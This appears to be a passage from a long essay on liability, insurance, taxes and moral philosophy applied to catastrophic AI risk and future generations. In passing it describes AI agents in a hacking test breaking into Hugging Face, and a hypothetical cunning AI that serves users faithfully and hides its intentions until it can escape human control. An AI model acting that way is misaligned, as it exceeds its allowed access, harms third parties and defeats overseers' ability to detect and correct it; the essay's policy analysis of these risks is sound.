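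The largest developers are probably not judgment-proof for losses of this size. Trout had expected the opposite, but concluded that other pressures, such as the race for market share and founders' optimism, do more to make developers less careful. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

But $20 billion is small compared with the harm that could come from the disasters that most worry AI researchers. On the earlier valuation, an accident that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm, 500 times as much. Trout puts the combined surplus of all US property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, which would cover about 11% of that harm. If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or claim damages.

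### Victims who cannot sue

Even a rich company will discount harm that nobody is likely to sue over. In the table, halving the chance of a lawsuit reduced the high-harm firm's care by nearly a third. Shavell named several reasons why victims might not sue, all of them common with health and environmental risks. A patient may never learn whether his lung cancer came from his workplace. Some harms appear only after many years, and others are spread so thinly that no single victim would find a lawsuit worthwhile.

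People harmed by AI may be unable to tell whom to sue. A hospital may be unable to discover which model, if any, helped to write the malware that shut it down. A rejected job applicant may not know that she has anyone to sue. Where many AI agents from different companies interact, Trout thinks courts would be unlikely to hold developers responsible under existing law, because nobody could show whose agent caused the loss.

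Hugging Face was unusually well placed to sue over the break-in, because it was a company with lawyers and OpenAI, which developed the AI agents responsible, was rich. But even OpenAI took more than a week to trace the attack to its own agents. If it had not investigated, Hugging Face might not have known whom to sue.

Future people are the extreme case because they cannot sue before they exist, and by the time they can, the developer may have closed and the evidence may be lost. For them q is close to zero, so a developer's wealth makes little difference.

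### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Requiring developers to buy insurance would help victims of companies that could not otherwise pay. Companies with few assets tend to buy too little voluntarily. If someone with $30,000 in assets bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

The effect of insurance on safety depends on whether the insurer can observe a firm's precautions. If it can, it will charge a premium equal to the expected harm, p(x)h. The firm then minimises the combined cost of precautions and expected harm, x + p(x)h, as society would want. If the insurer cannot observe precautions, the premium stays the same however careless the firm is, and a fully insured firm in Shavell's model takes no care. He describes an electric utility worth $200 million that the law requires to buy $1 billion of cover for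 its nuclear plant. Without insurance, the utility would have some reason to take care because an accident could wipe out its $200 million, but once insured it might cut back on inspections and training if the insurer would not notice.

An AI insurer could check whether a developer had secured its model weights or paid for outside tests. It would find it much harder to tell whether a new training method had given a model goals that nobody intended. For risks of that kind, compulsory insurance might do little to improve safety, or even reduce it.

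Trout (2024) is more hopeful, and proposes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that AI developers should have the same kind of liability for catastrophic accidents as US nuclear operators. Liability would be strict, so victims would not need to prove carelessness, and exclusive, so they would claim against the developer and not its suppliers or customers. It would also be limited, because insurers will not sell unlimited cover at an affordable price. Developers would have to insure themselves up to the limit.

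American Nuclear Insurers, which provides nuclear operators' liability cover, sends specialist engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with the owners. The utilities also jointly own a mutual insurer, which requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the safety body whose findings could reach the federal regulator. Trout expects AI insurers to behave similarly. The risks are so large that they would have to pool their money, and an insurer with no competitors has good reason to fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules, since it would keep the savings from fewer accidents.

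The nuclear precedent gives less support for replacing regulation with insurance, because nuclear insurers worked alongside a federal agency that could shut plants down. We can't tell from their record how they would have managed alone. Trout presents insurance as an aid to regulation, not a full substitute. Trout also suggests that setting the liability cap far above $200 billion would mainly make developers do less, rather than make them more careful. But wherever the cap is set, victims or taxpayers would bear any harm above it.

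Developers are unlikely to buy the necessary cover unless the law requires it. Existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for each claim. In the 2025 paper, Trout therefore recommends a narrow requirement that covers only catastrophic risks and encourages a specialised insurer or mutual. The requirement would bar developers from using an insurer they own, because it would have little independence.

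### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes holding developers liable for the risk of disasters too large for anyone to pay for, when a smaller accident reveals that risk. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes an AI system with the wrong goals that does only limited harm before people notice. A more cunning system might have served its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control. Ordinary damages would cover only the harm that occurred, so Weil would have the court add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked.

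Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million, but no court could collect damages for the catastrophe. Suppose the model also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a near miss that does $50 million of harm. Ordinary damages for the near miss would cost the developer $500,000 on average. To make the developer account for the catastrophe too, a court would have to add $10 billion to those damages.

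If the chance of a near miss were much lower, at 1 in 10,000, the award would have to be $1 trillion, which no developer could pay. Weil concedes that his scheme would not work very well if developers expected near misses to be rare. It would be least effective against a system clever enough to hide its intentions until it could carry them out.

Developers might also learn to prevent the warnings without preventing the catastrophe, for example by training a model to avoid small, visible misbehaviour. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil argued that punitive damages should therefore depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated. A developer would then pay most for the kinds of accident whose prevention also makes a catastrophe less likely. This is sensible in principle, but a jury would have to estimate a correlation that AI researchers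 dispute.

American law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. The $10 billion award would be 200 times the ordinary damages. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people who are not part of the lawsuit. That group includes nearly everyone an AI catastrophe would have killed. A legislature could change many of the rules on punitive damages, but not these constitutional limits.

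Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises the constitutional problem and three practical ones: suitable near misses may be hard to find, courts' estimates would vary widely, and developers facing unpredictable awards might spend more on lawyers rather than on improving safeguards.

Weil's proposal, outlined in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, combines punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance, with more cover required for models with more dangerous abilities. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability should have the leading role because it directly addresses the main problem, that developers put other people at risk. He was replying to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who saw lawsuits mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation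 arrived.

### A tax equal to the expected harm

A tax could reach developers whom lawsuits miss, because the government would collect it before anyone was hurt. Suppose officials charged each firm in Shavell's example its expected harm, p(x)h. The high-harm firm would pay $13.2 million if it took ideal care, and $35 million if it spent only $4 million on care. It would choose ideal care even if no victim could sue, and it would never have to pay $175 million. Economists call this a corrective tax, or a Pigouvian tax after Arthur Pigou, who proposed such taxes in 1920.

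To set a tax, officials must estimate the harm in advance, while a court can measure the harm that occurred. Shavell regards this as an important difference between taxes and liability. If officials thought the high-harm firm could do only a quarter of the damage it really could, the firm would spend $5.6 million on care instead of $12.2 million. It would spend the same amount under liability if only one victim in four sued. So a tax can solve the problem of missing lawsuits but still lead the firm to underspend on care by just as much.

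Choosing what to tax is also hard. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, explain that a corrective tax must be based on something measurable that tracks the harm. Electricity use is easy to measure, and taxing it may suit the burden that data centres place on local power supplies. The same tax would be a poor way to reduce pandemic risk, because a developer would owe the same amount whether or not it prevented its model from giving advice on viruses. Trout makes a similar criticism of the fees that the US government charged nuclear operators for backing their liability. The fees depended on a plant's maximum power, so operators could lower them by building smaller plants but not by running them more carefully.

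Trout proposes that each developer pay a fee for every large training run. In return, the government would cover the developer's liability for disasters too big to insure. To get better estimates of the risk, Trout would survey independent experts and the developers themselves. A method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward respondents for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. Under the right conditions, respondents do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to do the same.

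Developers would still want to make the risk look small, so officials could leave out a company's own survey answers when calculating its fee. The fees could pay for safety research. The survey might well reveal what experts really believe, but they can still be badly wrong about an event that has never happened.

Faivre and Cen see practical advantages in taxes. Governments already know how to collect them, and the US Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. But they treat taxes as a complement to other rules. A company that pays a tax may keep taking the risk, which is reasonable if the tax equals the harm. If the tax is far too low and there are no other rules, nothing stops the company. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, who model AI with unknown harms, similarly favour combining mandatory testing with liability.

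### Liability law in Europe and the United States

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove that a company's carelessness had harmed them. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on carelessness therefore still depend on the laws of each member state.

The European Union adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers must pay, even if they were not careless, for injuries, property damage and lost data caused by a defective product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and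 the victim shows that the claim is likely true.

These rules protect outsiders as well as customers, so they help raise q in Shavell's formula. However, only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. The directive also does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so the rejected job applicant would have to rely on other laws.

In the United States, developers mainly face ordinary negligence and product liability law, which judges have developed case by case. Ramakrishnan describes a first large group of lawsuits over general-purpose models, several of them about suicides. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let a mother pursue most of her claims over the death of her son, who had used the company's chatbots.

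Legislators have begun to change the rules too, mostly with cases like this in mind. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the system acted on its own. Victims must still prove the rest of their case. The families in the chatbot lawsuits often have records of the conversations and know which company to sue, but victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack would usually have neither advantage.

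## Is it wrong to impose a risk on people who have not agreed to it?

Liability and taxes make a company pay for the harm it causes, but paying does not give it the right to cause that harm. A burglar who leaves full payment for what he takes has still wronged the owner. Whether an AI developer wrongs the people it endangers depends on what people owe one another, and moral philosophers disagree about that.

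### People with nothing to offer

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that moral rules are the terms that rational, self-interested people would accept because each of them gains from cooperating, a view philosophers call justice as mutual advantage. In Gauthier's original version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, the parties measure each person's concession as a share of the most she could have hoped to gain, then choose the terms that make the largest such share as small as possible. If two companies could earn $100 million together and nothing apart, they would split it equally, and someone who added nothing to that sum would get none of it.

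This leaves out many of the people who most need protection. The rejected job applicant has nothing the developer wants, and neither do future people or the patients of a hospital that an AI-assisted attack might shut down. A self-interested developer would therefore have no reason to accept a rule for their benefit.

Gauthier added a restriction, adapted from John Locke, that nobody may come to the bargain with advantages gained by making others worse off. This seems to count against a developer that saves money by endangering strangers. But in Gauthier's theory, people respect the restriction because others would not keep to an agreement that began with coercion. That reason does not apply to a developer's treatment of people who can neither help nor hinder it, since it needs no agreement with them.

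Defenders of mutual advantage reply that healthy people would agree to insure everyone against disability, since any of them might need help one day. But a healthy person is less likely to make a claim than someone who is already disabled, so if she cared only about herself, she would refuse to pay the same premium. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* argues that the theory can protect vulnerable people but concedes that it may not always.

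The bargaining power of outsiders exposed to AI risk depends largely on whether they can organise. A public of 300 million voters that can threaten to shut a company down has plenty to bargain with, but it must first overcome the free riding and transaction costs that prevented a private deal. If AI eventually did most paid work, many people would have less to offer than they do now, and on this theory they could claim less.

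### Duties to people who cannot bargain

Robert Goodin reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985). He argued that special duties, such as a doctor's duty to her patients, arise because another person's interests depend heavily on what we choose to do. People usually explain these duties by a promise or an accepted role. But the only doctor on a flight ought to help a passenger who collapses, even though she has promised him nothing. On this view, an outsider's weak position strengthens her claim on a frontier developer, because she cannot protect herself and only a few companies can put the safeguards in place.

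But vulnerability does not determine how much care the developer must take, or for whom. A patient whose only hope is a drug that AI might discover is also vulnerable to the developer's choices, including a decision to wait for more safety tests.

Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), objected to unchecked power even when nobody abuses it. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but he still lives at the master's mercy. Pettit calls this domination, meaning that one person can interfere in another's choices without having to consider that person's interests. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their riskiest work, which probably made outsiders safer. But each company decided for itself when to stop and when to resume. Pettit's argument counts against that arrangement even if every decision was right, and it supports rules that a company cannot drop and that the public can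 challenge.

The comparison between a developer and a master is imperfect, because a developer does not want an accident and usually cannot direct one at a particular person. But the developer does control how much danger everyone else lives with. Pettit also worried about domination by the state, and a regulator that answered to nobody would replace one dominating power with another.

Under the test in T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), a particular action is wrong if every set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would rule it out. Endörfer's *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025) explains the test with a choice between killing one man, Bob, and letting ten million people suffer slight discomfort. Bob has a very strong reason to reject a principle that lets others kill him, while each of the ten million has only a weak reason to reject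 a principle that protects him. Because the test compares one person's burden with another's, the weak reasons cannot be added together, and killing Bob is wrong under the test however many people would be uncomfortable.

Despite its name, Scanlon's contractualism doesn't require people to have anything to trade. A penniless outsider has as good a reason to object to a deadly risk as a billionaire does.

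### Why a right to refuse would forbid ordinary life

Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that a resident will die. If every resident had a right to refuse that risk, any one of them could keep out all the cars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) says that citizens with such a veto would create "a society of stalemates". Almost everything people do, from heating a house to flying on holiday, would need the consent of thousands of strangers.

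Robert Nozick doubted in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that anyone could justify ignoring risks below some limit. Stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, and if a certain loss has no minimum size, it is hard to see why a possible loss should have a minimum probability. A limit would also be easy to get around. If developers could freely impose any risk of death below one in a million, a company could divide a dangerous release into 100 updates, each with a risk of 0.9 in a million, and expose everyone to a total risk of about 90 in a million.

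Nozick considered letting people impose some risks on others if they compensated anyone they harmed. This resembles the liability rule that Calabresi and Melamed described, and it works well for damage such as a broken fence. But Nozick pointed out that people would live in fear if anyone could break their arms and pay for it afterwards, and that paying the injured would not compensate those who were frightened but unhurt. It is also impossible to compensate someone who has been killed.

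In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, Hansson (2003) proposed that people may impose risks on each other as part of a fair exchange. By default, everyone has a right not to be endangered by others, but others may expose her to a risk if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. For example, you may drive past my house because I may drive past yours. The risks need not be of the same kind, so the risk from a farmer's tractor can be exchanged for the risk from a courier's van.

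One-sided risks are harder to justify this way. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm to debris falling from an aeroplane. Like Jeb, most people who live with the risks of frontier AI impose no comparable risk on the developer. The exchange can be fair to them only if they get enough other benefits, such as better medicine or cheaper goods.

### Three hundred deaths

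To apply Scanlon's test, we need a way to weigh a risk against a loss that is certain. In *ex ante* contractualism, we consider each person's prospects beforehand, so a one-in-a-million risk of death counts as only a millionth of a death. In the *ex post* version, we consider the losses of those who will be harmed. If we know that somebody will die, that person's complaint counts in full, even though nobody yet knows who it will be.

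Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defended judging by prospects. In one of Frick's examples, described by Rüger (2018) in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another leaves 999 in 1,000 fully healthy and fails for the rest, so about 1,000 children will die. If life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 on a scale where full health is 10 and death is 0, the safe vaccine gives each child 8 and the risky one gives her 9.99 on average. Someone choosing for a single child would pick the risky vaccine, and Frick argues that we should do the same for all of them. We could tell every family that we did what was best for their child. Scanlon once favoured the *ex post* approach but changed his mind, crediting Frick.

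AI risk differs from the vaccine case, where the children run the risk for their own benefit. Suppose an AI product exposes each of 300 million outsiders to a one-in-a-million risk of death, and all the benefits go to other people. At $10 million a life, the risk costs each outsider $10, as in the earlier bargaining example. About 300 people will die. If the deaths are independent, the chance that nobody dies is practically zero.

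The table compares the two versions of Scanlon's test with an ordinary comparison of total costs and benefits. Each customer gains $100 from the product.

| Customers and deaths | Total costs and benefits | Prospects beforehand | Losses of those harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million customers, about 300 scattered deaths | Stop | Go ahead | Stop |
| 200 million customers, about 300 scattered deaths | Go ahead | Go ahead | Stop |
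| 200 million customers, and a one-in-a-million chance that all 300 million outsiders die together | Go ahead | Go ahead | Perhaps go ahead |

In the first row, customers gain $2 billion and outsiders lose $3 billion. The product does more harm than good, but it passes the *ex ante* test because one customer's $100 gain outweighs one outsider's $10 loss, and the test does not allow outsiders' complaints to be added together. The test therefore protects poorly against risks spread thinly over many people.

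The *ex post* test has the opposite fault. It would stop the product even if 200 million customers gained $20 billion, because no customer's $100 can outweigh a death. It would ban all air travel for the same reason. Endörfer thinks critics exaggerate this problem, partly because a person who knows she will be properly compensated has a weaker complaint. But compensation weakens Jeb's complaint about his arm much more than it weakens complaints about 300 deaths.

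The last row has the same number of expected deaths as the one above it, 300, but the most likely result is that nobody dies. Endörfer treats a harm as foreseeable only if it is almost certain to happen to someone, and accepts that even an *ex post* contractualist might discount a less certain harm. The test that is strictest about scattered accidents could therefore be more lenient about a small chance of a national catastrophe. Most people would probably find that backwards, and adding up expected deaths does not explain their reaction either, since both rows have the same total.

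### What judging by prospects leaves out

Endörfer argues that the *ex ante* view is callous towards people like Jeb. If losing an arm is as bad for him as losing $1 million, a one-in-a-million risk of losing it is as bad for him as losing $1. A dollar paid in advance would then settle his complaint, and the view gives no reason why anyone would owe him more after the accident. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could give each outsider a $10 voucher and owe nothing to the families of the 300 dead.

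Rüger objects to the *ex ante* version of Scanlon's test with a case in which a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one weak and 25 very thick. You must let him shoot either at the weak box, which will kill the hostage inside, or at the other 25, which will disfigure those hostages and reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, you should save her under both versions of the test. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected well-being of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so under the *ex ante* test you should let Zeta die. Rüger cannot see why not knowing who is in the weak box should make that right.

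A similar problem could arise with AI. Suppose the 300 expected deaths would all occur among 3,000 patients whose hospitals run outdated software, so that each patient has a one in ten chance of dying. Until somebody investigates, each member of the public seems to face a one in a million risk. Once the developer knows which hospitals are in danger, each patient's complaint becomes 100,000 times stronger, although the danger has not changed. Developers that prefer not to know are already a problem under liability law, and this test would give them a moral excuse as well.

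Frick's partial answer is that the excuse works only if the decision-maker has spent as much on finding out as could justifiably be expected, so it would not cover a developer that skipped a cheap test. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* instead proposes discounting each complaint by the objective risk, not by what the decision-maker knows. That would seem to protect the 3,000 patients even before anyone identified them, though a regulator would still have to discover the objective risk to act on it.

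These disputes matter most for small risks. In some surveys of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe was 5% or more, and a 5% chance of death is 50,000 times greater than a one-in-a-million chance. If those estimates are anywhere near right, and the catastrophe would kill nearly everyone, an outsider has a very strong complaint on either version of the test, and no ordinary convenience for a customer could outweigh that complaint.

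### What could stand in for consent?

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies kept building more capable systems. They could not have asked everyone on Earth for permission, and if they had needed everyone's consent, a single refusal would have stopped them. So if they are entitled to continue, it must be for some reason other than individual consent.

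A developer can argue that outsiders will share in the gains, for example through new medicines. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) sets a demanding standard for this argument. A practice that permanently exposes people to serious risks is acceptable if it is the only way to prevent greater risks, if it leaves each person's rights better protected overall, and if society looks after those harmed. Exposing some people to such risks merely to improve other people's opportunities does not meet this standard.

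A developer might reply that its AI will prevent pandemics, or that a less careful rival would otherwise build the same thing. The first argument works only if no safer system could prevent them. Every company in the race can make the second argument, but they cannot all be the most careful. The second argument is also much weaker if a common rule could slow them all down.

Patients who would die while waiting for a safer system have a real claim, but Scanlon's test may give it too much weight. Suppose early AI would raise one patient's chance of survival by 50 percentage points while exposing everybody else to a 5% risk of death. If we compare individuals' complaints by how much each person's chance of survival changes, hers is the strongest. The test therefore favors early AI, even though 400 million of the other eight billion people would die on average. When the stakes are this large,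 refusing to add up people's losses seems much less attractive than it did in Bob's case.

Imposing a risk on people who have not agreed to it might be acceptable if they would have agreed under fair conditions. John Harsanyi and John Rawls both imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. Harsanyi's choosers assume they are equally likely to be anyone, and pick whatever gives the best average result. Suppose life today is worth 8, life with safe superhuman AI would be worth 9, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would be worth 0. Harsanyi's choosers would accept any risk of catastrophe below about 11%.

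Rawls's choosers know nothing about the probabilities and make the worst position as good as possible. They would apparently refuse the gamble, since it could leave them dead. But without AI, some people will also die young of diseases it might have cured, so the worst position may be equally bad either way. Rawls also designed his argument for choosing the basic structure of a society, not for deciding whether to gamble on a technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that the thought experiment adds anything to the moral assessment of real risks. As Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls, an imaginary agreement is not an agreement, so it gives a developer no authority to act, and a company that relies on one is attributing its own calculation to the public.

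A democratic legislature can permit a risk without everyone's consent. Those who lose the vote have had an equal say and can try to reverse the decision. The public has no such power over a company's board. Legislative approval comes closest to answering Pettit's complaint because it takes the choice away from the people who profit from the risk.

A majority vote would not make every risk acceptable. A majority that voted to test a dangerous drug on a minority would still wrong them. An AI catastrophe could also cross borders. If a country of 300 million people authorised a risk to all eight billion, fewer than 4% of the people in danger would have had a vote, and future people would have had none.

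A legislature does not authorise a risk merely by failing to forbid it. People may generally do what the law does not prohibit, and a society that required a vote on every invention would have few of them. But this presumption of freedom is weakest when inventors themselves say their invention might kill everyone.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* asked for something close to democratic authorisation. It calls for a ban on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that such AI can be developed safely and kept under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in" for developing it. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the initial supporters included the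 AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The statement now has 71,390 signatures.

In the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), executive director Anthony Aguirre said, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the call, described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction, and denied that it was a ban in the usual sense.

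Both conditions are needed. Scientists can estimate how dangerous a system is, but they have no special authority to decide whether everyone else should accept the danger. Public support alone could rest on a mistaken belief that the system is safe. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that, for a non-expert, the chance that the experts are wrong may account for most of the risk. Suppose scientists put the chance of disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that their analysis is wrong and the true figure is one in 1,000. A sensible outsider should then put the risk at about 11 in a million.

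The Statement doesn't define "strong public buy-in". It could mean a referendum, an act of a legislature or a favourable opinion poll, and the public could be one country's or the whole world's. These differences matter because a poll measures opinion but doesn't authorise anyone to act.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the Statement counterproductive. He argued that without worldwide coordination, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, and that a global body able to prevent this would itself be dangerous. He also did not see how existing research could continue if developers had to prove safety first. The blogger thezvi, who signed the Statement, agrees in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that nobody can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. Max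 Tegmark, the institute's president, replied to Ball that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to enforce.

Pettit's readers should share Ball's worry about a global body, because an enforcer with unchecked power could dominate everyone. But this is an objection to one way of enforcing a ban, and it does not show that developers have the right to go ahead without asking. Courts, elected governments and treaties can also limit an enforcer's power. The Statement makes a much better case that developers lack permission than that a worldwide ban would work.

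### Wrong, but should it be illegal?

Breaking a promise to a friend is usually wrong, but few people think it should be illegal. Before the state forbids a wrongful risk, it needs a rule officials can apply, enough evidence to enforce it, and some confidence that enforcement won't do more harm than the risk. A developer may therefore wrong outsiders by releasing a model even if no workable law would have prevented the release.

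The law may also have good reason to restrict companies when none of them does anything seriously wrong alone. Steigleder gives the example of car exhaust. One car's fumes don't noticeably affect anyone's health, but the fumes of millions of cars make people ill, and only a general rule can solve the problem, since one driver giving up her car does not. Similarly, if many companies each released a model that made cyberattacks slightly easier, each could truthfully say that its contribution hardly mattered.

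Steigleder thinks the state has a duty to protect people from wrongful risks and not to restrict others more than necessary. If its rules are too weak, it fails the people in danger, and if they are too strict, it violates the freedom of those who could have acted safely. For catastrophic risks, he would accept rules that are somewhat too strict, unless the rules themselves could cause a catastrophe.

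Nozick was more concerned about the people whom a prohibition restricts. If the law bars a man from driving because he has epilepsy, he can't do something that nearly everyone else may do, and Nozick thought those who gain safety should compensate him for that disadvantage. The argument gives a frontier developer little claim to compensation, since training the world's most powerful AI models is not a normal part of life. A disabled person who relies on an AI assistant might have a stronger claim if a new rule took it off the market.

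Permission to impose a risk can also come with conditions. Endörfer quotes the philosopher Rahul Kumar, who thinks a principle that permits commercial flights can meet the objections of people on the ground if it requires airlines to take proper care and entitles anyone they injure to compensation. Similar reasoning could apply to the hacking test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face could reasonably reject a principle that lets a developer run such tests in a poorly isolated environment. It would have much less reason to reject one that requires secure isolation and payment for any damage, because the tests help protect companies like Hugging Face from other attackers.

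## What is owed to people who do not exist yet, and who can speak for them?

Someone who will be born in 2150 cannot bargain with an AI developer today, sue it or vote against the government that allows its work. Even if she could sue later, damages would not change a decision made before her birth. *The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation* describes this as an imbalance of power and time, because later generations have no say in earlier generations' decisions and cannot hold them to account.

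Courts have occasionally let living people sue on behalf of people not yet born. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), the Supreme Court of the Philippines allowed a group of children to challenge logging licences for themselves and later generations. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in a 2021 climate case that the state must protect future generations, but that they do not yet have rights anyone can enforce for them. Even where courts allow such lawsuits, living people choose which cases to bring and what to ask for.

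### A victim who owes her life to the policy

Suppose a legislature must decide whether companies may sell AI-designed crops immediately or must first test them for ten years. Immediate sale would make food cheaper for a century. But the crops would slowly poison the soil, and people born 200 years from now would live 60 years on average instead of 80.

The decision affects which people will exist, so it is hard to say whom immediate sale would harm, even though the harm seems obvious. Cheaper food changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and a couple who conceive a month later will have a different child. After 200 years, probably nobody alive would have existed if the legislature had required the tests. If a woman dies of the poison at 60 after a life worth living, she cannot truthfully say that the decision made her worse off, because without it she would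 never have lived.

Derek Parfit described the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his examples, a community buries nuclear waste where no earthquake is likely for several centuries. The policy raises the community's standard of living, but many centuries later an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people. None of them would have existed if the community had chosen a safer policy. Bostrom (2003) argues in *Astronomical Waste* that if morality is only about making particular people better or worse off, our effects on people in the far future give us almost no reason to act one way or another.

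Parfit did not accept that conclusion. He thought one outcome could be worse than another even if it was worse for nobody. If the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if they live for 60 years than if a different set of people live for 80. This principle resolves the crops case but does not cover choices that also change how many people will live. Parfit looked for one that did, and admitted he had not found it.

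James Woodward argued in 1986 that an act can wrong someone even if it leaves him better off. If an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race and the plane then crashes, the refusal saves his life but still violates his rights. Similarly, a legislature's decision that leads to a woman's food being poisoned might violate her rights even though she would not exist without that decision. Critics reply that she may be glad of the decision and would waive the right if asked. And unlike the man, she could never have had a life in which the legislature respected her right.

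Caspar Hare suggested that officials should sometimes care about whoever fills a certain role. A road safety officer, for example, should want people who have car accidents to suffer milder injuries, even if her rules change which people have the accidents. This reply suits legislation. A building code protects whoever will live in a house, and we don't ask whether the code affected when their parents chose to conceive. The reply also fits Scanlon's test, which lets us compare the standpoints people will occupy without knowing who will occupy them.

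David Boonin, by contrast, accepts that such choices do not wrong anyone. But even he could object to a policy that harms today's children, many of whom may be alive in 2100. Most of the AI disasters that worry researchers could happen within those children's lifetimes.

The non-identity problem has less force when a policy determines whether anyone will live at all. A developer whose AI caused human extinction could not defend its decision by saying that future people owed their lives to it, because there would be no future people, though this also means that none would exist to complain. We then have to ask whether it is bad that people who could have had good lives never exist, which is a question in population ethics.

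On the total view, which adds up everyone's well-being, the absence of future people would be an enormous loss. This view also implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with wonderful lives. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we do. Extinction would then be terrible for the eight billion people it killed, but the lives that never began would not add to the loss. On this view, it is hard to explain why it would be wrong to create a child who would only suffer, since that child does not exist yet either.

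### How much does a distant harm count?

A legislature that wants to protect future people must still weigh harm in 200 years against costs today. Governments usually do this by discounting, which means reducing a future cost or benefit by a fixed percentage for each year until it arrives. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report that the US Environmental Protection Agency uses annual rates of 2% and 3%, while the White House office that reviews regulations has told agencies to use 3% and 7%.

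To discount a harm at 3% for 200 years, we divide it by 1.03 two hundred times. The rate matters a great deal over such a long period.

| Annual discount rate | Value today of $1 trillion of harm in 200 years |
|---|---|
| 1% | $137 billion |
| 2% | $19 billion |
| 3% | $2.7 billion |
| 7% | $1.3 million |

At 7%, a safety rule that cost $2 million would be too expensive even if it was certain to prevent the whole trillion.

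One reason for discounting is that money can earn a return. If a government invested $2.7 billion at 3% a year, the fund would reach $1 trillion in 200 years and could compensate the victims in full. But someone would have to set the money aside, and governments would have to leave it alone for two centuries. The fund also would not help people killed by an AI disaster.

Another reason to discount future harms is economic growth. If incomes grow by 2% a year, people will be about 52 times richer in 200 years. On a common assumption, an extra dollar will do them only one fifty-second as much good as it does us, which justifies a discount rate of about 2%. This reasoning applies to ordinary financial losses, but being richer does not make it less bad to die at 60. Growth may also stop if the harm is a catastrophe that wrecks the economy.

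Uncertainty can also justify some discounting, since future people may not exist to suffer the harm. If something else has a one in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, there is an 18% chance that nobody will be left after 200 years. The trillion dollars of harm should then count as about $820 billion, which is still far more than any figure in the table.

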